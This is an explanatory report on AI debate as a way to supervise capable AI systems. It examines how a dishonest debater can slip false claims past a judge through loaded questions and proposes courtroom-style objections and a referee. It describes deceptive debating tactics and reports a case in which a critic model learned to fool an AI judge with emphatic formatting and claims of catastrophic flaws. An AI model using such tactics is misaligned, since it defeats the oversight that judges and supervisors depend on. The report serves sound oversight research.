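# Court Rules Against Loaded Questions and Their Use in AI Debate

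## AI debate and the problem of questions that carry false claims

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a debate judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Some versions let the debaters question each other. A question can assume a claim that nobody has argued for. For example, "Where does the extra water go?" assumes that there is extra water. A debater defending a wrong answer can use such questions to introduce false claims without the debate judge noticing. Lawyers can do the same to a jury, and trial courts have rules against it. Those rules are an obvious source of ideas for people designing AI debates.

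### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks where ordinary supervision fails. A person can show a system how to do some tasks, and can recognize a good attempt at others that they cannot demonstrate, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip. On harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. Irving and colleagues propose that the two systems continue this exchange until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

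In the basic round, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debate judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the rest of the debate, because the debate was needed only to produce a reward.

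Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the judge hears one line of argument rather than everything that matters about the two places.

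Complexity theory gives some support for this hope. If the judge is a simple program, H, that runs in polynomial time (roughly, fast enough to be practical), then alone it can answer questions in the class P. If one system gives H a possible answer x to check, the two together can handle the class NP. If an opponent then looks for an objection y, the first debater wins only if it has a move x that survives every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. With a polynomial number of alternating moves and perfect play on both sides, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

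Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some very large number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too. Bob says which half is wrong, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. They continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, this takes about n steps. Bob can win because Alice had to state the false figure and the rules let him challenge it.

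AI debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting.

### Consultancy, and how the bet has fared

Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser faces the judge without an opponent, to find out what the second debater contributes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and let the judge ask questions for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce whatever they rate highly, so that it learns to sound truthful if the raters can't tell true from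 false.

The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, arguing about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would presumably do better. In 46% of the debate errors, the honest debater had missed an argument or a piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. When GPT-4 debated instead of people, the advantage of debate disappeared.

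With stronger models, debate has again proved useful, at least for human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that people assessing disputed claims about COVID-19 were 70.1% accurate after debate and 60.0% accurate after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help. Even after that gain, accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

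The results are different with AI judges. Without any instruction to hold a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates that Carro and colleagues generated, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beats consultancy once the judge is capable enough. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), standard debate reached only 49.2% on expert-level questions, compared with 62.1% when the two models could change their minds and work together on the point they disagreed about. But the paper assumes that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and it concedes that a dishonest model would threaten both methods.

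*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes training with an AI judge's verdict as the reward (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). One model, Alice, solved mathematics problems, and another, Bob, attacked the solutions. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on an AI judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. Bob also learned to write in bold and capitals and to announce catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers had to cap the length of Bob's visible text because, in preliminary runs without a cap, Bob fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed. They suggest that a different protocol, or rules in the judge's prompt, might help.

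This report uses "protocol" as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) does, to mean the rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. Most protocols cover turns and length in much more detail than what a debater may ask.

### Where questions come in

The judge in an AI debate can ask questions that carry false claims. Michael and colleagues gave the judge a turn in every round, with up to 750 characters for questions and comments, and Rahman and colleagues let judges direct questions to either debater. In consultancy, the judge can test the adviser's claims only by asking questions.

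Debaters can also question each other. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report on experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. In the early, free-form debates, the dishonest debater, who defended the wrong answer, often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one exchange about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what that meant, then asked another question to try to gain control of the discussion.

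Barnes and colleagues responded with a formal cross-examination. A debater puts a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and the copy answers in up to 200 characters. The questioner can ask perhaps ten times out of the judge's sight, choose the most useful answer, and quote the question and answer to the judge as evidence in place of an argument. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the judge can see the answers.

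Many AI debates include no questioning. Carro and colleagues had each debater write three statements of at most 100 words, and the judge only read them. A debater in this format can still put a question in a statement and leave the judge to think about the answer.

### The ice cube

In one of the puzzles Barnes and colleagues used, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

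The water level stays the same when the ice melts, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and melting doesn't change the weight of the ice. The University of Illinois' *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007) gives this explanation for plain ice, but adds that the melting ice cools the water, which shrinks very slightly. An air bubble in the ice doesn't change the result. A cube of 100 cubic centimetres, 20 of them air, contains 80 cubic centimetres of ice weighing about 73.6 grams, and the air weighs almost nothing. The floating cube therefore displaces 73.6 grams, or 73.6 cubic centimetres, of water. When the ice melts, it becomes 73.6 grams of water and fills exactly the space the cube took up below the surface. A bigger bubble makes the cube lighter, so it floats higher and displaces less water, but it also produces less water when it melts, by the same amount.

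Suppose the dishonest debater says that the level rises. If it states that the cube leaves behind more water than it displaced, the honest debater can reply with the sum above, and the debate judge can compare the claim with the refutation. The dishonest debater could instead ask, "Where does the extra water go when the bubble opens?" If the honest debater names a place, it accepts that there is extra water. If it explains that there isn't any, it uses some of its limited text on something its opponent never asserted, and may look as if it is dodging the question. The question's presupposition, the claim it takes for granted, is that there is extra water. The question is loaded because that claim is false.

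The rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote would probably make this worse. The judge is told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, which implies that any claim both debaters accept is true. Barnes and colleagues even count building up a pool of agreed claims as an advantage of cross-examination. An honest debater who answers a loaded question carelessly would add a falsehood to that pool. Refusing to answer also has a drawback, because the questioner can quote an evasive answer to the judge. Their example of a non-committal answer is "the claim is framed in the wrong way", and an honest debater asked about the extra water would have to say something very close to that. Their rules allow objections to particular claims and to the overall structure of an argument, but include no separate objection to a question.

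This argument is based on how the rules work. The experiments above compare whole protocols, so they don't show how often a loaded question misleads a debate judge, or by how much. Direct evidence has to come from research on people answering or hearing questions, much of it about trials.

### The courtroom as a model

In a jury trial, lawyers for the two sides present much of their evidence by questioning witnesses. The side that called a witness asks questions first, in direct examination, and the other side follows with cross-examination. A lawyer who thinks a question is improper objects to it. If the judge agrees, the judge sustains the objection and the witness does not answer. Otherwise, the judge overrules the objection and the witness must answer. The jury watches and decides at the end what happened.

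If the ice cube example came up in a jury trial, a lawyer arguing that the water rises might ask a physicist on the witness stand where the extra water goes. The opposing lawyer would object that nobody has shown there is any extra water, and the judge would sustain the objection. The first lawyer would then have to ask whether melting produces extra water at all, and the physicist could say no.

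| Jury trial | AI debate | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | Referee (proposed) | Rules on whether a question is allowed |
| Jury | Debate judge | Decides which side is right |
| Lawyer asking the question | Questioning debater | Chooses the question and its wording |
| Witness | Questioned debater | Answers |

The proposal adds a referee, which could be a person or a model. The protocols of Irving, Barnes and Michael and their colleagues have no referee. Irving and colleagues compared debate to trials before this proposal did. They thought legal argument was a useful analogy because experts in court explain technical details to juries who know nothing of the field, and they wanted to better understand when legal argument reaches the truth.

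Some people doubt that borrowed rules will help much. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, recommends copying cross-examination and other features of competitive school debating. Two former competitive debaters who have run AI debate experiments replied that human debating is a better guide to how debates go wrong than to how they should work. One of them added that each extra role or rule would need a good reason, because additions make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken the benefit of having a model train against itself. It seems fair to apply the same standard to adding a referee.

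The analogy also fails in two ways that affect the design. A witness usually has no case to win, and a lawyer can object to the question. The questioned debater is a party to the dispute and must make any objections itself as well as answer, and the debate judge has reason to suspect that either move is tactical. But the debater also gets its own turns, in which it can argue back at greater length than a trial judge would allow a witness.

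The other difference is timing. A jury has usually heard the question by the time a lawyer objects, and the trial judge can only tell the jurors to ignore it. In a written debate, a referee could read each question first and withhold the bad ones. If a bad question still reached an AI judge, the operators could delete it and give the corrected transcript to a fresh copy of the model. Both steps are proposals, but the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues designed already keeps the questioning from the debate judge until a debater quotes it, which gives a referee a natural point to step in.

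## What a question takes for granted

A referee who reads each question before the debate judge does would need a way to work out what the question assumes. A definition from the logicians Belnap and Steel provides most of what the referee needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, they held in 1976 that a question presupposes a statement exactly when the question can have a true answer only if the statement is true. By an answer they meant a direct answer, one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question", whether or not it is true. For example, "Gerald Ford was the President in 1978" is a direct answer to the question of who was President of the USA that year, although the President was Jimmy Carter.

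A question can be treated as the set of its direct answers. It presupposes P exactly when every answer in the set entails P, meaning that the answer can't be true while P is false. "Did the water level rise?" has two direct answers, "It rose" and "It did not rise". Only the first entails a rise, so the question doesn't presuppose one. "Why did the water level rise?" has many direct answers, but they all have the form "It rose because …", so it does presuppose a rise. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* discusses a similar question about a man's reasons for arson, where every direct answer amounts to "Rex started the fire because …" or "Rex started the fire in order to …".

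### All, half or none of it

Suppose the dishonest debater in the ice cube example, who says that the level rises, asks, "How much of the rise in the water level comes from the water that fills the bubble?" The honest debater knows that the level stays the same, but any quantity given in answer grants that it rises. Even "none of it," which looks like disagreement, means that none of the rise comes from the water that fills the bubble, and the dishonest debater can then ask what does cause the rise. To avoid granting the rise, the honest debater has to deny the presupposition with a corrective answer, such as "The level doesn't rise." Most theorists follow Belnap and Steel in not counting a corrective answer as a direct one, and a debate judge who was expecting a quantity may not count it as one either.

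A small change of wording can remove the problem. The honest debater can answer "How much does the level rise?" with "by nothing", which grants no rise. Theorists disagree about questions like this. The argumentation scholars van Eemeren and Snoeck Henkemans class "Who have you quarreled with today?" as unfair because it treats a quarrel as an agreed fact. The logic tutorial *Complex Question* argues instead that a person can properly answer that they haven't quarrelled with anyone. The dispute is over what counts as a direct answer, which theories define differently. For a referee, it's probably enough to ask whether a short, ordinary answer would let the respondent deny the claim, as "by nothing" does and "none of it" doesn't.

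### Why "no" is not enough

Greek philosophers used this trick on one another. In a version credited to Eubulides, a contemporary of Plato, you still have whatever you haven't lost, and you haven't lost horns, so you have horns (Oxford University Press, 2017). If this is turned into the question "Have you lost your horns?", answering either yes or no concedes that you once had some. Walton (1999), in *The Fallacy of Many Questions*, retells a story about Alexinus of Elis, who asked another philosopher whether he had stopped beating his father. The man replied, "I was not beating him and have not stopped," but Alexinus insisted on a plain yes or no.

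Textbooks file such questions under the fallacy of many questions, a heading that goes back to the ancient world. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle described a slightly different case, in which a questioner combines several questions and wants a single answer. If A is good and B is evil, the question "Are the two good?" has no correct one-word answer. Aristotle's remedy was to separate the questions straight away. This also works on loaded questions, because each contains an unasked question. An honest debater who is asked "Does the level rise? If so, how much of the rise comes from the water that fills the bubble?" can say no to the first question and then doesn't need to answer the second.

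The philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of presupposition explains why a simple denial fails. On his account, one statement presupposes another if the first is neither true nor false unless the second is true. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) gives the example of "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed. The logician Malinowski points out that, with very weak extra assumptions, this definition is equivalent to a simpler one, on which S presupposes P when both S and not-S entail P. "The rise comes from the water in the bubble" and "The rise does not come from the water in the bubble" both entail a rise, so the honest debater gains nothing by moving from one to the other.

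Strict logic offers an escape. According to *How to give someone Horns. Paradoxes of Presupposition in Antiquity* (2012), the Stoics apparently solved the horns puzzle by finding a hidden conjunction that the negation can cover. If "You have not lost your horns" denies that you had horns and lost them, it is true of anyone who never had any. An honest debater could defend "none of it" in the same way, but few listeners would hear it like that. In *Presupposition*, a handout for a Stanford linguistics course, Potts (2025) notes that people generally assume that someone who denies a statement accepts its presupposition. If someone says that Sam quit smoking, a person who replies "No", "Wrong" or "I doubt it" has not disputed that Sam used to smoke.

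### How silence turns into agreement

Philosophers have also studied how presuppositions change during a conversation. Stalnaker (2002) describes them in terms of common ground, the background information that the participants presume they share. People can know the same thing without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, Betty emails Fred and Barney separately to say that she'll be in town tomorrow. Both men know it, but it would be common ground between them only if she had emailed them jointly. A debate transcript works like a joint email, since both debaters and the judge know that the others can read it.

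Von Fintel (2000) explains in *What is Presupposition Accommodation?* that when somebody asserts something and the others accept it, the assertion joins the common ground and rules out the possibilities in which it is false. At the start of the ice cube debate, the debaters have left open whether the level rises, stays the same or falls. If a debater asserts that it rises and everyone accepts this, only that possibility is left. The honest debater will dispute the assertion. But a debater who asks how much of the rise comes from the bubble hasn't asserted a rise. The question is appropriate only if a rise is already in the common ground, so one might expect it to fail otherwise.

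A question often succeeds even when people haven't yet agreed to what it presupposes. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, called the reason accommodation and wrote that missing presuppositions "straightway come into existence, provided that nobody objects". He contrasted conversation with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls (pitches outside the strike zone). A batter who walks after three has broken the rules, and walking doesn't create a fourth ball. In conversation, acting as though everyone had agreed to a claim tends to make it agreed. Lewis also saw that people can fight over this, as when two debaters each try to get the other to grant parts of their case.

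Most accommodation is harmless and saves time. Potts gives the example of "My dog is energetic". Nobody interrupts to ask whether the speaker has a dog, but they would question "My giraffe ate my homework". People accommodate more easily when the speaker seems knowledgeable and the claim is unsurprising. This is a problem in an AI debate, where the judge may not know which claims should be surprising. To a layperson, it sounds plausible that a melting ice cube produces extra water. An apocryphal story suggests that even experts can make this kind of mistake. In the story, Charles II asks the Royal Society why a dead fish makes a full bowl overflow when a live one doesn't, and the members try to explain a difference that doesn't exist.

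Potts also cites an analysis of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. Verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true, correlated with successful persuasion. The correlation doesn't show that the presuppositions caused the persuasion, and the verbs sometimes had the reverse effect when writers used them about their own research.

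Rejecting a presupposition usually means interrupting the conversation. Linguists, including von Fintel, use this interruption as a test. If "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that …" would be a natural reply, whatever completes the sentence is probably a presupposition. Suppose a debater says, "The rise comes from the water in the bubble." "Wait a minute, I didn't know that the level rises" sounds natural. "Wait a minute, I didn't know that it comes from the bubble" sounds odd, because the debater was presenting that as new information.

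An honest debater who doesn't challenge a presupposition therefore risks accepting it. Barnes and colleagues' rules nearly formalize Lewis's proviso. If a debate stops with rounds remaining, the judge must assume that there are no obvious objections to any unchallenged claim. The rules don't specify whether a presupposition counts as a claim, but a judge could easily treat it as one.

Objecting to an assumption also takes more words than making it. The words "the rise" take up eight characters, while "There is no rise: the cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount" takes up more than ninety, nearly half of the limit for an answer in cross-examination. The honest debater has to get this right every time, because the questioner can repeat the question and choose which answer to quote. If a copy of the honest debater answers carelessly 5% of the time and the mistakes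 are independent, the chance of at least one careless answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

### The same question before and after a concession

None of this makes the question about the rise improper in itself. Walton discusses the question "When did you stop cheating on your income tax returns?" If the respondent has admitted nothing, giving any date amounts to confessing. But if the respondent has already admitted in court to cheating, it is reasonable to ask when it ended. Walton therefore defines a loaded question as one that presupposes something the respondent is not committed to. He calls such a question a fallacy only when the questioner uses it to stop the respondent from giving a reasonable reply or backing out of the allegation.

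The ice cube question can also pass or fail this test, depending on what the debater being asked has already said. It is loaded if the dishonest debater puts it to an honest debater who has said that the level stays the same. But if the dishonest debater has said that the level rises, the honest debater can fairly ask how much of the rise comes from the water that fills the bubble. This is a good question because any figure the dishonest debater gives will be hard to reconcile with the weight of the ice.

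But there is no rise, and a judge who skims the exchange might conclude that both debaters believe in one. Walton's test protects the respondent, but an AI debate also has to protect the judge, which is a reason to call a question loaded if its presupposition is false, even when the respondent has accepted it. The honest debater can avoid this problem by asking, "On your account, how much of the rise comes from the water that fills the bubble?" This takes for granted only that the other debater's account includes a rise, which is true.

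A debater can also concede something by mistake. An honest debater who answers "none of it" has technically accepted that the rise happened, and later questions could build on that. The rules of an AI debate could let debaters openly withdraw a concession and could treat any later question that relies on it as loaded.

Pilgram and Polcar (2007), in *Questioning the fallacy of many questions*, object that Walton's account puts too much weight on whether the respondent wants the commitment. Showing people that their own commitments count against them is one of the most reasonable ways to win an argument. The dishonest debater would much rather not answer the question "Does the floating cube displace its own weight of water?", since a truthful yes damages its case. But the debater is free to say no and defend that answer, so the question isn't a trap.

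### Kinds of faulty question

Loaded questions are one of several kinds of question that can mislead a debate judge, and courts have objections to most of them. The table gives an ice cube example of each kind and lists what a referee would need to recognize it. "Record" means the claims and evidence properly before the debate judge at that moment. Using this classification in AI debate is a proposal.

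| Kind | What is wrong with it | Ice cube example | What a referee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | Presupposes a claim that is false or that the other side disputes | "How much of the rise comes from the water that fills the bubble?" | The wording to find the claim, then the record or the facts |
| Leading | Suggests the answer wanted | "The level rises, doesn't it?" | The wording |
| Compound | Puts two or more questions with room for one answer | "Does the air escape, and does the level rise?" | The wording |
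| Argumentative | Makes a point or an attack and asks for no information | "How can anyone who understands floating say that the level stays the same?" | Mostly the wording |
| Misquoting | Attributes to the other debater something it did not say | "You said that the bubble adds water. How much?" | The record |
| False either-or | Offers a choice that leaves out the true answer | "Does the level rise or fall?" | The wording to find the options, then the facts |
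| Mere insinuation | Raises a suspicion without presupposing or asserting it | "Did my opponent invent the weight of the ice?" | The questioner's grounds for asking |

People often confuse leading questions with loaded ones. "The level rises, doesn't it?" is leading because it suggests the answer "yes", but "no" is a complete and truthful answer. "The extra water spills over, doesn't it?" is both leading and loaded, because even answering "no" accepts that there is extra water.

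The compound question in the table needs a yes for the air and a no for the level. Aristotle noticed that compound questions do no harm when the same answer is true of every part, and Walton points out that nobody minds "Will you pick up Fred and deliver him to the university at three o'clock?" A referee who banned all compound questions would lose some useful ones. Walton is more wary of compound questions that are also loaded. At a town meeting on race, President Clinton asked a participant who objected to racial preferences whether the US Army should abolish "the affirmative-action program that produced Colin Powell", yes or no. With either answer, the participant would accept Clinton's claim that the program produced Powell.

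A false either-or is a loaded question that presupposes one of its listed options is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?", read as a choice between the three, presupposes that Jones lives in one of them. Walton describes a police investigator who asked a young man with an intellectual disability where he had hidden a murder weapon, "in the field or the chimney?" The man said the chimney, and the police found nothing there. He had not been near the scene at the time of the murder, and he later said that he had picked one of the options to please the investigator. Anyone can see that "rise or fall" leaves out "stay the same" in the ice cube example, but it might take an expert to spot the missing option in a question about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry.

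Misquoting questions are easier to police because their presuppositions are about the debate itself, so a referee can check them against the transcript without knowing any physics. Paraphrases need more judgement. For example, if the honest debater wrote that a bigger bubble makes the cube float higher, "You said that the bubble lifts the cube" is a fair paraphrase, but "You said that the bubble lifts the water" is not.

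A question can insinuate something without presupposing it. "Did my opponent invent the weight of the ice?" can be answered directly with "no", which concedes nothing. The suspicion may remain after the answer, and Walton remarks that merely raising a question can ruin a reputation. Roberts, in *Just-asking questions*, studies questions that set a topic for later discussion even though nobody present is assumed to know the answer. These questions have no special grammatical marking, so a referee can't identify them by their form. A question is a legitimate challenge rather than an insinuation if the questioner has a good-faith basis, meaning adequate grounds for believing what the question implies. For example, a debater that had found a discrepancy in the figures would be right to ask about the weight of the ice.

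### What a referee can learn from the wording

Linguists use the term "triggers" for words and constructions that regularly introduce presuppositions. Potts's list includes "the", "quit", "realize" and questions with "why". A presupposition normally remains when a statement becomes a question. "Sam stopped smoking" and "Did Sam stop smoking?" both take for granted that Sam smoked. A language model could probably find the triggers in a debater's question and write out each presupposition as a plain statement. For the question about the rise, the list would include "The water level rises" and "Water fills the bubble".

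Such a list would contain a lot of clutter. "The water level" presupposes that the water has a level, which no debater will contest. Even a false presupposition may do little damage. *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* distinguishes failures that wreck the whole statement from those that are merely disruptive. If a debater asks whether the level rises in "the tall glass" and the glass is short, the honest debater can say no and move on.

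The list would also miss some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates presuppositions attached to particular words from those that come from the conversation, such as the assumption that the listener is interested. Potts counts "Are you really looking for a job?", from a spam email, among the harder cases to explain. "Are you really going to rely on the weight of the ice?" is similar. It suggests that relying on the weight would be a mistake, although a debater can answer yes without agreeing.

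Once a referee has the list, it can check the record to see whether the other debater has accepted or disputed each claim. Checking whether a claim is true is much harder. A referee who knew whether the water level rises could settle the debate without a debate judge. In practice, a referee would mostly have to rely on disputes, and could ask the questioned debater which presuppositions it rejects before requiring an answer. But a dishonest debater could reject true presuppositions to block good questions. If it denied that floating ice displaces any water, the honest debater would have to argue that it does before asking how much. That would use up text, but the debate judge could at least see the disagreement.

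## What courts require before a question may be asked

Trial judges, much like the referee, were not at the scene and usually can't tell whether a question's presupposition is true, so they ask whether the evidence so far supports it. American courts base a set of objections on this test. They also place a duty on lawyers who want to ask about something that nobody has proved yet.

### The judge's control of questioning

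Under Rule 611(a) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024), the judge should exercise "reasonable control" over the questioning of witnesses, so that it is effective for determining the truth, doesn't waste time, and doesn't harass or unduly embarrass the witness. Crushendo's *FRE 611 Mode, Order of Evidence*, a study guide current to November 2026, gives the same purposes. Carolina Academic Press' *Other Common Objections*, a textbook section, lists compound and argumentative questions among the many objections that lawyers use although the rules don't name them. The committee that drafted Rule 611 left these objections out on purpose because it thought detailed rules for questioning were "neither desirable nor feasible". *Alaska Comm. R. Evid. 611* (2024), Alaska's commentary on its own version of the rule, repeats the committee's note.

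Lawyers must therefore connect each objection to Rule 611(a) themselves. The Oklahoma Bar Association's *Mock Trial Objections* (2018) lists assumed facts, misquotation and compound questions under the clause about truth, and argumentative questions under the clause about harassment. California is similar. According to DeAmicis's *Trial Objections* (2024), an outline for public defenders, no section of the state's Evidence Code specifically bans these questions, so lawyers rely on section 765, which requires judges to control questioning.

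Most of these are objections to the form of a question. vLex's *Objections To Form*, from a manual for Virginia lawyers, defines such an objection as one that the questioner could fix by rephrasing, so the lawyer can still ask about the same subject. A referee in an AI debate could likewise send a bad question back for rewording, so that the honest debater could still pursue a good point it had phrased badly.

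### Four objections to form

Suppose a witness to a road accident has testified that a car was doing "about forty" as it reached a junction. Nobody has yet testified about the colour of the traffic light.

| Objection | Sample question | Usual ruling | Permitted rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes facts not in evidence | "How fast was he going when he ran the red light?" | The judge sustains it until there is evidence of a red light | "What colour was the light?" |
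| Misstates the testimony | "You said that he was speeding. By how much?" | The judge sustains it if the witness did not say that | "You said that he was doing about forty. What was the speed limit?" |
| Compound | "Did you see the light change and hear the brakes?" | The judge usually sustains it if one answer would be unclear | "Did you see the light change?", then "Did you hear the brakes?" |
| Argumentative | "How can you expect anyone to believe you from that distance?" | The judge usually sustains it, but may allow it on cross-examination | "How far were you from the light?" |

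The first objection is the courts' main defence against loaded questions, and vLex's *Trial Objections* also calls them by that name. According to the manual, a question is improper if it assumes a fact for which there is no evidence or treats a disputed fact as proved. The second part applies when, for example, one witness says that the light was red and another says that it was green. There is evidence of a red light, but a question that includes "when he ran the red light" treats the dispute as settled. The lawyer could ask instead, "If the light was red, as Mrs Lee told us, would he have had time to stop?"

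DeAmicis explains the harm by quoting a 1947 California decision, McDonald v. Price. The questioner is trying to bring before the jury "facts which could not be proved" and which may be entirely false. Better Chancery's *An Objectionable Objection* (2011), a post about practice in Mississippi, notes that lawyers still have broad scope to develop new facts, provided they don't frame their questions as if those facts were already established. Lawyers often respond to the objection by offering to lay a foundation, which means producing the evidence before asking the question.

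Both vLex guides warn about questions that begin "Did you know that …". If a witness answers no to "Did you know that the light was red?", the answer suggests to the jury that the light was red and the witness failed to notice. "Know" is one of the verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows, so a referee could flag it automatically.

Misquotation is common because lawyers often introduce a question by restating earlier testimony. DeAmicis advises defenders to object strenuously, since a misquotation can fool the judge as well as the jury. If the judge can't remember what the witness said, the court reporter can find the passage and read it aloud. In a debate with a transcript, this check takes almost no effort.

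A compound question can have a second fault that remains after it is split. WomensLaw's *Quick Guide to Objections in Court* gives the example "Why did you go into the house and who was there?" Once this is split, the first half still presupposes that the witness went in, so a referee would need to check each part again. DeAmicis also describes a shortcut that would work badly in an AI debate. When a lawyer objects that a question is ambiguous, the judge may ask whether the witness understood it, and will probably overrule the objection if the witness says yes. A capable debater will nearly always understand a tangled question, but the debate judge, whether a person or a model, may misjudge which part a short answer was meant for.

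Argumentative questions are the hardest to define. The Objections Guidebook's *Argumentative Question* (2022) applies the label when a question serves mainly to persuade the jury rather than to elicit information. In *People v. Chatman* (2006), the California Supreme Court described such a question as "a speech to the jury masquerading as a question". Often the questioner doesn't expect an answer. The Virginia manual's examples include "Why aren't you telling the truth?", which is also loaded. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, a driver is asked to agree that being drunk and out of control of the car was the reason for running a red light. A driver who says no may be denying only the reason, which leaves the claim about running the light undisputed.

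Judges tolerate more argumentative questions on cross-examination. The manual's suggested reply to the objection is "This is cross-examination." California's courts try to set a limit, and in a 2019 appeal one of them repeated that cross-examination may be assertive and even harsh but may not be argumentative. Applying that rule depends heavily on the judge's impression of the question, so two judges could easily disagree about the same one.

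An AI debate shouldn't adopt this objection unchanged. In *Insyst Ltd v. Applied Materials* (2010), a California appeal court that quoted the Chatman definition also cited a 1911 case about a challenge to a witness to reconcile inconsistencies. The objection there was that the challenge called for an argument, and a witness is supposed to supply facts. But a debater is an advocate as well as a witness, and "How do you reconcile your two figures for the weight of the ice?" may be the best question in the debate. The narrower rule proposed here would suit debate better. It would let a referee refuse a question if no answer to it would give the debate judge any information about the dispute. The Oklahoma list treats argumentative questions as a kind of harassment, but they also affect the judge, so designers shouldn't drop the objection altogether just because the witness is a model.

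### Questions that state their assumptions

Courts let lawyers ask an expert to assume something if they state the assumption openly. A lawyer might ask an engineer, "Assume that the car left thirty metres of skid marks on a dry road. How fast was it going?" The engineer can answer without vouching for the skid marks, and jurors who don't believe the car left them know to ignore the answer. The assumption about the skid marks is harder to notice and remove if the lawyer asks, "How fast was the car going when it left the thirty metres of skid marks?"

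According to the Virginia manual, even when a lawyer openly asks an expert to assume facts, the record must already contain admissible evidence of them, and the question must include enough of them for the expert to form an opinion. It must not misstate the evidence, rest on other opinions or on argumentative inferences, or require the expert to resolve conflicts in the evidence. DeAmicis gives a similar rule for California, where the hypothetical must be based on facts that the evidence shows. Judges may relax these conditions on cross-examination, when a lawyer wants to test the expert's competence by changing the assumptions.

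Federal courts don't require hypothetical questions. Rule 705 normally lets experts give an opinion and their reasons without first stating the underlying facts, although a cross-examiner can require them to disclose those facts. Rule 703 allows an opinion to rest on inadmissible facts if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. An expert's opinion can therefore rest on unstated assumptions, and the opposing lawyer must uncover them.

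The open form would be useful in the ice cube debate. Suppose a debater asks, "If the glass held seawater, would the level rise when the ice melted?" The answer is yes. The cube weighs about 73.6 grams, and seawater weighs about 1.025 grams per cubic centimetre, so the cube displaces about 71.8 cubic centimetres. The ice then melts into 73.6 cubic centimetres of fresh water, about 1.8 more than it displaced. The honest debater can concede this and still maintain that the level stays the same in the puzzle, where the glass holds ordinary water.

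The danger of a hypothetical question comes after it is answered. In the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues designed, the questioner chooses which answers to quote to the debate judge, so a dishonest debater could quote "Yes, the level would rise" without the assumption behind it. One proposal is to allow hypotheticals but require any quotation of the answer to include the assumption. A second is to drop the court's demand for supporting evidence when a question only tests the other debater's reasoning, since the demand seems unnecessary if the assumption is always quoted.

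### The good-faith basis

A strict ban on asking about unproved facts would severely limit cross-examination. In a criminal trial, the defence usually questions the prosecution's witnesses before calling its own, so much of what it wants to ask about is not yet in evidence. Rule 104(b) deals with a related problem by letting a judge admit evidence whose relevance depends on another fact, on condition that the party proves that fact later.

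Under Rule 608(b), a judge may let a cross-examiner ask about particular things the witness has done if they bear on whether the witness is truthful. If the witness denies them, the rule generally bars the lawyer from proving them with outside evidence. The jury has then heard an accusation and a denial, and cannot tell whether the lawyer invented the accusation. The main protection against invented accusations is the requirement that the lawyer have a good-faith basis for asking.

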